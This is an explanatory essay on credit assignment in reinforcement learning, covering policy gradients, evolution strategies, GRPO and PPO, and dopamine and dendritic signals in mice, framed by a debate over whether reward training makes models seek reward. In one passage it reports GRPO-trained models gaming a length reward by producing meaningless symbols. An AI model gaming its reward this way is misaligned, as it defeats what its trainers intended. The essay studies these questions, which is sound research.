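This is the right calculation for improving the network, since pushing unit C's input even higher would achieve nothing. But it is a poor guide to which parts of the network produced the action, and people debating reward-seeking often assume that those parts get the credit.

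Turner made this assumption in the original version of *Reward is not the optimization target*, which described reward in policy-gradient methods as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner added a note that this "is not true in general" and rewrote the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The note doesn't include an example, but units B and C above are two. Unit B may have been active just before the reward, yet the update makes it less active. Unit C did much to produce the action, but the weights that feed it barely change.

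The correction also applies to the pizza example. If a person learned by policy gradient, a successful evening would strengthen the thoughts that would have made it more likely had they been slightly stronger, rather than every thought that led to it. A settled habit of going out on Fridays might already be at its limit, like unit C, while a faint thought about how rewarding the pizza will be could still get stronger.

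This supports Hubinger's argument more than Turner's. Turner argued that training can't strengthen a motive the learner never acts on. Unit D is a single-unit counterexample, since it played no part in the action but would still become more active. A dormant tendency to think about reward could gain strength in the same way if the network already contained it and connected it to the rewarded action. So could any other dormant tendency that would have favoured the action, which means exact gradients don't single out thoughts about reward.

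### How much exactness buys

Language models have billions of weights, so if exact structural credit were essential for training them on rewards, weight perturbation should fail badly. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested weight perturbation on models with up to 8 billion weights. In each round, the method makes 30 versions of the model, each with different random noise in every weight. These versions answer the training questions, always choosing the most probable token, so any difference between their scores comes from the noise. The method then moves the original weights towards the noise in versions that scored above average and away from the noise in versions that scored below it.

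In a model with a billion equally important weights, averaging over 30 versions would leave the scatter in each weight's credit almost 6,000 times larger than the credit itself. Yet the method beat two policy-gradient methods at Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The two were GRPO and PPO, which uses a critic to estimate a separate advantage for each token. All the methods evaluated the same number of training samples.

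| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (30 attempts per question) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases, evolution strategies matched the final performance of the policy-gradient methods with less than a fifth of the evaluations.

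Qiu and colleagues suggest that their method's advantage comes from drawing its noise once for a whole trajectory, as in Züge and colleagues' long tasks. A policy-gradient learner instead makes a random choice at every token, and all these choices affect the final score. Their method doesn't assign exact credit among the weights, but it avoids much of the noise that accumulates over time. They also suggest that only a few directions in weight space may matter after pretraining, which would explain why 30 versions are enough. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test either directly.

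The result comes from one kind of puzzle and fairly small models. The tuning, at least, didn't favour evolution strategies, which used the same settings throughout, while each policy-gradient experiment had its own search for good settings. More importantly, backpropagation had already trained all of these models on text, so evolution strategies only had to adjust them. Inoue's network started from random weights, and there weight perturbation was far slower. Exact structural credit may therefore matter much more for building a capable network than for adjusting it with rewards afterwards.

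In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes earned this reward by producing a few meaningless symbols, and stopped only when the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies earned about as much reward without any penalty and never produced such answers.

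Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that evolution strategies raise the average reward of many similar models, so a trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights doesn't persist. This would protect against such tricks however precisely the learner assigned credit, so the result doesn't show that more precise credit leads to more reward-seeking. Also, a model that has learned to print symbols doesn't necessarily expect or want reward.

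### What the pretrained model contributes

In practice, policy-gradient methods can also depart from the theoretical gradient. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO favoured whichever action the model was initially more likely to take. Exact derivatives don't prevent this bias, because it comes from how GRPO scores and combines its samples.

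The starting model also strongly influences which weights change. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of language models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Between 36% and 92% of the stored weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, usually left only 0.6% to 19% unchanged.

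Backpropagation may still have given credit to most of the weights that appeared unchanged. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format that rounds heavily, so a change of 0.001 to a weight of 1 disappears. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed as well. In five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, the locations of the visible changes were clearly similar, though far from identical. In one block of the network, 55 to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37 to 47% expected by chance.

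To test whether the pretrained model caused the pattern, Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights in two layers of another model without changing what the model computed. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those layers but stayed high in the others. Their explanation is that each step of reinforcement learning can change the policy only slightly, and that the pretrained model's structure steers these small changes away from its "principal" weights, which carry the strongest patterns in each layer.

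They then froze some of the weights during training. When only the principal half could change, the model learned worst. When they froze the principal and large weights and trained the remaining 70% or so, the results closely matched those of training the whole model.

These experiments show that the pretrained model strongly affects which weights change, but they provide less evidence about what the model learns. Two runs could change the same weights in opposite directions. Rearranging a layer also moves its existing knowledge to different weights, so an update that taught the model the same thing would also change different weights.

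Still, the results fit a suggestion in a footnote to Turner's essay that a network learns more easily when it can use concepts it already has. In Turner's example, someone who already runs away from wolves meets a bear and learns to run away from large furry animals in general. If rewards mostly adjust what a network has already learned, then what a language model has read about reward matters even if its gradients are exact.

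## How the brain divides credit among its synapses

Training software can calculate each weight's share of the credit because it has access to every other weight in the network. A synapse has only the activity of the neurons on either side of it and any chemical or electrical signals that arrive from elsewhere. How precisely the brain can assign structural credit therefore depends on how much information those outside signals carry. In models from the 1990s, they carry a single number, which dopamine broadcasts to every synapse. Recent experiments in mice have found signals that differ between brain regions and even between neighbouring neurons, although researchers disagree about what some of them do.

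### The three-factor rule

The simplest account of how reward changes a synapse is the three-factor rule. When two connected neurons are active at about the same time, their joint activity leaves a temporary mark on the synapse between them, which neuroscientists call an eligibility trace. The outcome then arrives, and dopamine neurons signal how much better or worse it was than expected. Every marked synapse changes in proportion to both its mark and the dopamine signal:

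Δw = η × δ × e

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η is the learning rate, δ is the dopamine signal and e is the eligibility trace. The trace combines two of the three factors, the activity of the neuron before the synapse and that of the neuron after it, and dopamine is the third.

Suppose the neuron before a synapse has an activity of 0.5 and the neuron after it 0.8, so the trace is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, a dopamine signal of +0.7 strengthens the synapse by 0.028, and a signal of −0.3 weakens it by 0.012. If the neuron before the synapse is silent, there is no trace and dopamine does not change the synapse. The rule assigns some structural credit because it leaves inactive synapses unchanged.

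Dopamine does little to distinguish between active synapses. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (Guan, Verch and colleagues, 2024) describes how it spreads through the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning from reward. Its concentration is about the same at all the synapses in a neighbourhood but can differ between parts of the region. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett says that this kind of learning works but is inefficient, because all the synapses get essentially the same signal.

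In the earlier example of units A and B, a reward for writing "substitute" should make A more active and B less active, but a broadcast dopamine signal makes both more active. Repetition doesn't necessarily separate them either. If their activity depends only on the problem, their traces are the same whichever word the network writes. The dopamine signal is +0.7 three times in ten and −0.3 seven times in ten, so the changes to each unit average to zero, whereas the exact gradient would on average push A up and B down.

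A different kind of trace solves this problem by recording how far each unit's activity departs from its usual level, which works if the activity varies slightly at random. When A is more active than usual, the network writes "substitute" a little more often and dopamine is a little higher on average, so A's active inputs gradually strengthen. When B is more active than usual, dopamine tends to be lower, so B's inputs weaken. This is Williams's REINFORCE, so it is unbiased but noisy, and Lansdell and colleagues note that such learning becomes much slower as the number of neurons grows.

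A three-factor rule can therefore be unbiased or can fail to teach some units anything, depending on what the synapse records. This failure mostly affects units in the middle of a network. A unit that directly selects an action is active when the network takes that action and quiet when it doesn't, so even a simple trace differs between actions. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, a 2016 review, similarly describes reinforcement learning in shallow networks as easy to implement biologically, but argues that deep networks need a more powerful mechanism.

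### A separate error for each layer

Since dopamine levels can differ between regions, different groups of neurons might receive different errors. Guan and colleagues tested how much a network can learn if each layer computes its own error and passes none to other layers. Each layer in their agents predicts the future reward each available action will bring. It then adjusts its own weights to reduce its TD error, the gap between this prediction and a better-informed one made a step later. The agent chooses actions by averaging the layers' predictions.

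The design builds on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's finding that a layer trained only on its own error can still learn features useful to the next layer. Guan and colleagues added connections that carry each layer's activity down to the layer below at the next time step, so upper layers can influence lower ones without sending them errors.

They tested the agents on 14 tasks against standard agents trained with backpropagation. The standard agents were versions of DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, for the games and simple control problems. For the simulated robots, they were two stronger methods, SAC and TD-MPC2.

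| Tasks | Trained with backpropagation | Result for agents with separate layer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DQN | About equal |
| Asterix and Freeway | DQN | Slightly better |
| Seaquest and Space Invaders | DQN | Worse |
| Five simulated-robot tasks | SAC and TD-MPC2 | Close or equal, but slightly slower to learn |
| Four simple control problems | Two versions of DQN | Better |

The layers seemed to work together. When Guan and colleagues removed the downward connections, performance fell moderately on most games and collapsed on Seaquest and Asterix, the two most complex. A single-layer agent failed at both, and doubling the layer's size didn't noticeably help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy rose from 48% in the first layer to 57% in the fourth, although no layer received errors from the ones above it.

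Within a layer, however, learning is much more precise than it would be with a broadcast signal alone. Each unit has a multiplier between −1 and 1 for each action, and the layer predicts an action's value by multiplying each unit's activity by its multiplier and adding the results. If the prediction was too low, gradient descent makes active units with positive multipliers more active and those with negative multipliers less active. It could therefore push A and B in opposite directions. To learn this way, a real synapse would need access to the multiplier as well as to dopamine, and Guan and colleagues don't claim that their mechanism for this has a biological counterpart.

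The experiments are good evidence that a network can learn fairly complex tasks without passing errors between layers, but weaker evidence that dopamine alone is enough. The networks were small, with two or three layers in the reward tasks, and the method can't yet handle tasks with very many possible actions.

### Reward combined with feedback

The brain also has many connections that run from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. A synapse could combine dopamine with feedback through these connections, so that dopamine indicates whether the action went well and the feedback indicates how much the neuron contributed to it. *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain* (Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema, 2018) developed a version of this idea, called attention-gated learning, for networks with several layers.

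In their set-up, the network looks at an image and predicts the reward for choosing each possible label. It usually chooses the label with the highest prediction. The output unit for that label then sends a signal back through the feedback connections, and only units that were active pass it on. Once the network learns whether its choice was right, it computes a single reward prediction error, and each synapse changes according to four factors:

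Δw = η × δ × pre × post × fb

The terms pre and post depend on the activity before and after the synapse, and fb is the feedback that reaches the receiving unit. If the network with units A and B chose "substitute", A would receive feedback of 2 and B would receive none, because only A connects to that word. A larger reward than expected would then strengthen A's active inputs and leave B's unchanged. If the network chose "expand" and the reward was smaller than expected, B's inputs would weaken.

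Pozzi and colleagues proved that, when the feedback connections match the forward ones, these changes are exactly those backpropagation would compute for the chosen action's prediction error. Structural credit can therefore be exact even when the dopamine signal is uniform, as long as something else carries the information that differs between neurons.

They compared the rule with ordinary backpropagation on three image-recognition tests. These results are for networks with three hidden layers, including layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image:

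| Test | Accuracy, attention-gated | Accuracy, backpropagation | Passes through the data, attention-gated | Passes, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 99.2% | 44 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 72.7% | 72.3% | 119 | 116 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 34.9% | 39.5% | 200 | 113 |

The networks trained with backpropagation received the correct label for every image, while the attention-gated networks received feedback only on whether their own choice was right. An untrained network choosing among 100 labels is wrong about 99% of the time. The gap on CIFAR-100 could therefore come from this difference in feedback, even if the attention-gated networks divided credit among their weights exactly.

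A later paper on the same approach, *Attention-Gated Brain Propagation* (Pozzi, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2020), reported accuracy equal to that of backpropagation, with training that took 1 to 3.5 times as long. The NeurIPS reviewers accepted the paper but asked for clearer limits on its claims. According to the meta-review, the model applies only to networks that select one action at a time by activating a single output unit. It therefore doesn't cover an animal moving several muscles at once.

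A more basic difficulty, which neuroscientists call the weight transport problem, is that the feedback connections have to match the forward ones. In Pozzi and colleagues' main simulations, the two sets started out identical, and the learning rule then changed both by the same amounts. Lansdell and colleagues point out that nobody has observed such symmetry in biological circuits. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) describes sending errors back through random connections instead, which removes the need for matching weights but makes the errors that reach each layer inexact.

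In Lansdell and colleagues' hybrid method, the network instead learns its feedback connections by trial and error, then uses them to estimate the gradient. Because these connections store information from many past trials, the network doesn't have to relearn each unit's role every time it receives a reward, as it would with plain trial and error.

### Dopamine signals that differ

The experiments described so far used artificial networks, so they can show that a mechanism would work but not that the brain uses it. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in mice learning a task over several weeks, in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Correct choices earned a drop of water. Of the 40 mice, 30 reached at least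 70% accuracy, typically after about 19 days.

Some mice learned to respond to the pattern on either side. Others used it on only one side, for example by choosing right when it appeared on the right and left whenever it didn't. Both strategies can work equally well, because the absence of a pattern on the right is also a clue.

Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in learning actions, reflected these strategies. A mouse that relied on the right-hand pattern had a strong dopamine response when that pattern appeared but not when the left-hand one did, even when it was equally accurate on both sides. An ordinary reward prediction error, which is based on everything that helps the mouse predict reward, would have produced a response to both patterns.

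Suppose this mouse is right 80% of the time on each side. If the prediction error used the mouse's full expectation of reward, it would be 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 after a correct choice on either side. If the prediction came only from patterns the mouse has learned to use, the expected reward on the left would be close to zero and the error would be close to +1. The recordings fit the second account, since dopamine responses to reward were small after the pattern the mouse relied on and large after the other one.

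These large responses didn't teach the mouse to use the neglected pattern. Liebana and colleagues suggest that the mouse may have had no neural representation of the pattern for dopamine to train. Under the three-factor rule, dopamine cannot strengthen a synapse that has no trace. This selectivity matters for the argument about reward-seeking because even a strong signal may strengthen only associations that the learner has already begun to form.

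Experiments with light-sensitive proteins, which let researchers control neurons with lasers, supported the interpretation. When the researchers suppressed dopamine release in the region throughout training, five mice stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance. In five other mice that had learned a one-sided strategy, the researchers triggered dopamine release after incorrect choices. This made the mice less accurate on trials with the pattern they relied on, but had little effect on other trials. Giving mice water after incorrect choices changed their behaviour on all kinds of trials, including those with no pattern. Dopamine in this region therefore accounted for only part of the effect of reward.

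Liebana and colleagues reproduced both results with a deep network that used three error signals. One reflected the network's total prediction, one only the visual patterns, and one only what stayed the same from trial to trial. A version with a single total error also developed the different strategies, but it couldn't explain why dopamine and water had different effects. Dopamine also behaved differently in a neighbouring region, the dorsomedial striatum, where it barely responded to rewards early in training. These findings are evidence against the idea that dopamine delivers the same number everywhere, but they don't show that it delivers a separate number to each neuron.

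### Opposite signals in neighbouring neurons

To find out whether individual neurons receive suitable teaching signals, researchers have to know which neurons should become more active and which less. In most tasks nobody knows this. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) chose which neurons should do which. The study, from Harnett's laboratory, appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

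In each of six mice, the researchers chose eight or ten neurons in the cortex and divided them at random into two equal groups. A computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the difference between the groups' average activities. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. If the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds, the mouse received a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the threshold so that about half of the trials would succeed by chance.

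Over 14 days, the mice learned the task mainly by reducing activity in the group that turned the pattern away. The two groups were intermingled and started out equally active, so a general change in brain activity couldn't explain the improvement.

The researchers looked for teaching signals in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Theorists had proposed that feedback reaches the dendrites far from the cell body, while ordinary sensory input arrives closer to it. Activity in the two places usually rises and falls together, so the researchers calculated how much stronger or weaker each dendritic response was than expected from the activity near the cell body.

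The two groups of dendrites responded in opposite ways as the pattern approached the target, whereas one shared error signal would have made them respond in the same way. The figures below are average dendritic responses in standard deviations, with higher numbers meaning stronger responses than predicted. The last two columns come from a separate set of mice in which the researchers disrupted the dendrites.

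| Pattern's movement | "Towards" neurons | "Away" neurons | "Towards", disrupted | "Away", disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the target | 0.005 | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Moving away from it | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

All six mice showed the opposite responses, which remained when the researchers looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods. This comparison matters because "towards" neurons are naturally more active when the pattern approaches the target, so the responses could otherwise have reflected the neurons causing the movement rather than receiving information about it. The differences are small, at about 0.15 standard deviations, so a single response would reveal very little about what a neuron should do, and the signal would have to accumulate over many responses.

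The researchers tested whether the signals mattered for learning by using light to activate inhibitory neurons that suppress the far dendrites. This eliminated the difference between the groups and most of the learning. In the last six days of training, the disrupted mice succeeded on 56% of trials, statistically indistinguishable from chance, while the ordinary mice succeeded on 80%.

However, the light also reduced the overall rate of activity near the cell bodies by almost 80% when the researchers measured its effect separately. They set the target from recordings made with the light on, so the task wasn't harder at the start. But mostly silent neurons may learn badly for reasons other than disrupted teaching signals. The test shows that learning required something the light suppressed, and the opposite dendritic signals are a plausible candidate.

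A separate signal for each neuron would be precise enough for exact structural credit, since backpropagation also computes one signal per unit. But the experiment showed only that the signals had opposite signs in two groups of neurons. It couldn't test whether neurons that contribute more receive larger signals, because every neuron in a group counted equally towards the pattern's angle. Francioni and colleagues also found that the signals followed changes in the error rather than the error itself, unlike those in standard backpropagation.

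### Other explanations for dendritic signals

Francioni and colleagues leave open whether the dendritic activity changes synapses or helps the neurons respond in the moment. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, found evidence that makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts after a sound, then moved both spouts to the right. Mice aiming for the right spout now hit the left one more often, and these errors rose from 6% to 42% of trials where the right spout was correct.

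The mouse corrected its movement after some errors but not others, so the researchers could tell whether activity was related to the error or to the correction. Activity in the far dendrites was specifically associated with corrections. At least in this part of the frontal cortex, dendritic activity after an error may therefore have more to do with the next movement than with learning from the last one.

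Schoenfeld, Tsai and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation in *Modeling unsigned temporal difference errors in apical dendrites of L5 neurons*. In mice learning to distinguish textures with their whiskers, some dendrites responded to unexpected outcomes, and these responses faded as the mice improved. Others responded to important sensations, especially the touch of the texture that predicted the outcome, and these responses grew. Both patterns matched the size of a TD error, regardless of its sign.

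An unsigned signal is the same whether an outcome is 0.5 better or 0.5 worse than expected, so it can mark a moment as important but can't indicate whether a neuron should become more or less active. Schoenfeld and colleagues suggest that the brain first identifies which moments matter and broadcasts this to sensory areas. Local synaptic changes then strengthen the responses of neurons that carried relevant information at those moments. On this account, credit is precise in time, and structural credit comes from local activity, much as in the three-factor rule.

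The two accounts may describe different parts of the cortex. Francioni and colleagues recorded from an area that combines visual and spatial information, while Schoenfeld and colleagues recorded from one that processes touch. The texture task also provides no independent way to tell which neurons should become more active, so if different neurons did need opposite signals, Schoenfeld and colleagues would have had no obvious way to sort them into groups. Their results, presented as a conference poster, are a good reason not to generalise from Francioni and colleagues' findings to the whole cortex, but they don't directly contradict those findings.

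### Cortical feedback as an approximate gradient

Two theories from 2026 describe how cortical feedback might approximate the gradient that backpropagation computes. Randall O'Reilly argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) that errors don't need their own connections or neurons, because changes in activity over time can represent them. In his theory, the cortex first predicts what comes next. About a tenth of a second later the actual outcome arrives, and its effects spread through connections that run in both directions between areas. If more activity in a neuron would have improved the prediction, that neuron becomes more active, and the size of the change approximates its gradient.

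This can produce learning only if synapses respond to such changes. O'Reilly cites an experiment on pairs of connected neurons in brain tissue. Researchers stimulated both neurons at one rate for a tenth of a second, then at another rate for the next tenth, and repeated this ten times. The synapses strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses per second and weakened when it fell from 50 to 25. They didn't change overall when the rate stayed at 25 or at 50.

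The last result is important because a constant rate of 50 produces the most joint activity, so a rule that simply strengthens synapses between active neurons would predict the largest increase there. The experiment is good evidence that synapses can respond to a change in activity, but it doesn't show that changes in activity in a living brain represent the right errors. O'Reilly's claim that no other theory fits the evidence as well is also a strong one, and he developed the theory himself.

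In this theory, the errors come mainly from predicting sensations. If the theory is right, the brain could use precise structural credit to learn about the world and something cruder to learn from reward. This would resemble how a language model learns from text and then from rewards, except that the language model uses backpropagation for both. An argument about whether people come to seek reward would then have to be about the cruder system, or about how the two systems interact.

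Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, propose that feedback to neurons' dendrites triggers rapid bursts of activity, which change the synapses. Their simulated circuits learned both image recognition and reward-based tasks. The theory also predicts that inhibitory neurons limit how many independent error signals the feedback can carry. The precision of structural credit could then lie between that of one signal for the whole brain and that of one for each neuron, and it could vary across the cortex with the number of inhibitory neurons.

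### Bias, noise and the size of the brain

Backpropagation still trains large networks far better than its biologically plausible substitutes do. One explanation, from a researcher who spent a long time working on such substitutes, is that most of them are biased, because they follow something slightly different from the true gradient to satisfy the constraints of biology. This does little harm in a small network and may even help by simplifying the problem. In a large network trained for a long time, the bias eventually limits performance, as it did for the critic in the earlier example.

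On this view, the brain may instead use an unbiased rule that is much noisier than backpropagation, and rely on scale to make it work. The three-factor rule with random variation in each neuron is one candidate. But its noise grows with the number of neurons, so scale would help only if it came with far more experience, or if only a few combinations of changes mattered. Qiu and colleagues' success with evolution strategies suggests that the second condition can hold, but only in networks already trained by backpropagation.

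Guan and colleagues' agents fit the idea that biased rules can do well on a small scale. Each layer reduces its own error and ignores its effect on the errors of the layers above, so its updates generally don't follow the gradient for the whole network. The agents nevertheless matched backpropagation on many small tasks. The attention-gated networks fell behind on the hardest image test, but this kind of bias can't explain the gap, because their structural credit was exact for the prediction they were trained on. Lansdell and colleagues' method compromises between noise and bias. It uses noisy trial and error to train much less noisy feedback, which introduces some bias whenever it is inaccurate.

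The dendritic signals in Francioni and colleagues' mice suggest at least one part of the cortex doesn't have to rely on random variation alone. Nobody has yet compared such signals with the true gradient closely enough to say whether they are biased. Liebana and colleagues' results are the clearest sign of bias in the brain, because dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum consistently left out part of what the mouse used to predict reward.

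Lorell's explanation of why people don't chase reward depends on the direction of such a bias, because it requires the brain to lose credit mainly for strategies aimed at reward. In Liebana and colleagues' mice, the bias favoured visual cues that the animal already used. If the same pattern held for people's goals, it would help keep someone who had never acted for the sake of reward from developing that motive, but it would strengthen the motive in someone who had.

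## How one final reward is spread over a language model's tokens

A score for a finished answer doesn't show which tokens contributed to it, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't estimate their contributions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO that needs less computing power and memory, since PPO's critic is typically about as large as the model being trained. A critic is also hard to train when the only score comes after the last token, because it has to predict that score accurately at every earlier token. GRPO needs no critic because it compares the scores of several answers to the same question.

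### Eight attempts at one problem

For each question, GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, but eight are enough to show the arithmetic.
2. A program or a reward model scores each attempt. Suppose two are correct and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
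4. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's result as its advantage.
5. The software uses these advantages to update the weights, as in any policy gradient.

The mean is 0.25. The formula in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), which divides by the number of attempts, gives a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Every token of a correct attempt then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

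If a wrong attempt contains nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, every token in all ten steps gets −0.58. A mistake that the model later noticed and fixed gets +1.73 if the attempt is correct. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, points out that a tool call likewise gets credit whenever the attempt succeeds, even if the call contributed nothing.

GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model. It stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has changed by a set proportion, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself. The first limit can make tokens in the same attempt contribute unequally to the update, but *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that these differences don't reflect what each action contributed to the outcome.

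When every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that GRPO therefore learns only from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the model has a 25% chance of answering a question correctly, all eight attempts fail about 10% of the time. If it has a 1% chance, they all fail 92% of the time.

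Even a group with mixed scores produces a fairly simple update, because each attempt contributes one direction of change multiplied by one number. Mishra and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on school mathematics, using groups of two, four or eight attempts. At every group size, the attempts' gradients lay mostly along about two directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to better estimates of those directions.

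### Why the credit is right on average

Suppose the model writes a useful substitution in half of its attempts. It succeeds in 40% of the attempts with the substitution and 10% of those without it, so its overall success rate is 25%. Most attempts with the substitution still fail, so the substitution receives a credit of −0.58 more often than +1.73. But its average credit is positive, at 0.4 × 1.732 − 0.6 × 0.577 = +0.35, while leaving it out averages −0.35. These averages equal the true advantages, +0.15 and −0.15, divided by the standard deviation of 0.433.

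Tokens that come after the substitution also get an average of +0.35, although they did not contribute to it. Suppose the next word is "so" 70% of the time and "thus" 30% of the time, and the choice doesn't affect the answer. Raising the probability of one word lowers that of the other. Each time the model writes "so", the update raises the score for "so" in proportion to 0.3 × 0.35, and each time it writes "thus", the update lowers that score in proportion to 0.7 × 0.35. Given how often each word appears, these changes cancel on average.

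In tasks with a reward after every round, GRPO's advantage for a late action includes rewards that the agent received before taking it. This error in the advantage depends only on what happened before the action, so it cancels in the same way as the undeserved credit for "so" and "thus", adding noise to the gradient but no bias. This answers one of Mishra and colleagues' criticisms, that the error is a bias that grows from round to round.

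GRPO departs from the true gradient in other ways. Each attempt's own score makes up an eighth of the mean that the software subtracts from it, so the update is on average seven-eighths of the correct size, which is harmless because the direction stays the same. Dividing by the standard deviation is a more serious change, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identifies it as a source of bias. Lambert notes that it produces larger advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If only one of eight attempts is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas if four are correct, each correct attempt gets +1. This changes how much each question counts when answers are marked only right or wrong, and it can also change the direction of the update when scores are finer.

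The original version of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a token in a 1,000-token attempt counts ten times as much as one in a 10,000-token attempt. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the updates also shrink as answers get longer during training, which slows learning.

### What length costs

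How much a token's credit varies doesn't depend on the answer's length. The substitution gets +1.73 or −0.58 whether the answer has 500 tokens or 23,000. But all the tokens adjust the same weights, so the substitution's contribution to the update is mixed with those of thousands of other tokens.

If the tokens' contributions to the gradient are roughly uncorrelated and each has a variance of V, the gradient from an attempt with L tokens has a variance of V × L. He and colleagues checked this by having a model with 7 billion weights answer one mathematics question 128 times. For each answer, they computed the gradient and its squared distance from the average gradient. In the part of the network they examined, this squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

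If only one token in the attempt matters, its average contribution to the update stays the same however long the attempt is. But the variance of the update, averaged over n attempts, is V × L / n, so n has to grow in proportion to L to keep that token equally easy to detect. Dividing the update by the attempt's length, L, doesn't help, because this shrinks the signal along with the noise.

Zhang gives these typical sizes for current tasks:

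| Task | Rounds of action and response | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 steps |
| Repairing software | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 or more rounds |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 or more rounds |

A hard competition problem, on which DeepSeek-R1 averages 23,000 tokens, would require 46 times as many attempts as a 500-token school problem. The software agents that averaged 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens would require 262 times as many.

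These multipliers rest on the assumptions that the tokens are uncorrelated and equally noisy, that the marks vary equally in short and long tasks, and that the decisive token matters as much in a long attempt as in a short one. If all the contributions rose and fell together, the variance would grow with the square of the length. The tokens are clearly not equally noisy, because a token the model was almost certain to write barely changes the weights. At the output layer, a choice between two words with probabilities of 99% and 1% adds about a thirtieth as much noise as a choice among three words with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

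The number of decision points may therefore matter more than the number of tokens. Zhang counts roughly seven to ten times as many decision points in a competition problem as in a school problem, a much smaller gap than 46 to 1.

Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a task with 100 rounds than in a task with one, but warns that no single multiplier applies everywhere. Under the assumptions above, the variance and the number of attempts needed grow by a factor of 100, while the typical error grows only tenfold.

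Long tasks cause trouble in practice. Zhang describes the RAGEN study, in which agents trained with a single final reward fell into an "echo trap" of repeating the same safe actions. The study attributes this to credit too noisy to distinguish productive actions from redundant ones. Zhang treats the result as evidence of one way training can fail, not as a general law about task length.

### Predicting the mark before it arrives

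PPO's critic is meant to reduce this noise. In the simplest version, a token's credit is the change in the critic's predicted chance of success, much like a TD error. With a perfect critic, the substitution would get a credit of +0.15 as soon as the model wrote it, and "so" would get none.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured how far real critics fall short of this. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics. From each step of a solution, they had the model finish 256 times and counted the right answers. The share of right answers estimates the true chance of success at that step to within about 0.03.

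By the end of training, the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true probability only about 65% of the time, and they were less accurate earlier. When Kazemnejad and colleagues also gave the critic five possible next steps from the same starting point, it picked the best one only slightly more often than random guessing would for most of training.

Too little training doesn't seem to explain this failure. The critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on the standard measure of critic quality, where 1 is perfect. But a critic can score well by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. The critics' errors also grew as the solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critics had memorised familiar openings and predicted poorly on the more varied text that followed.

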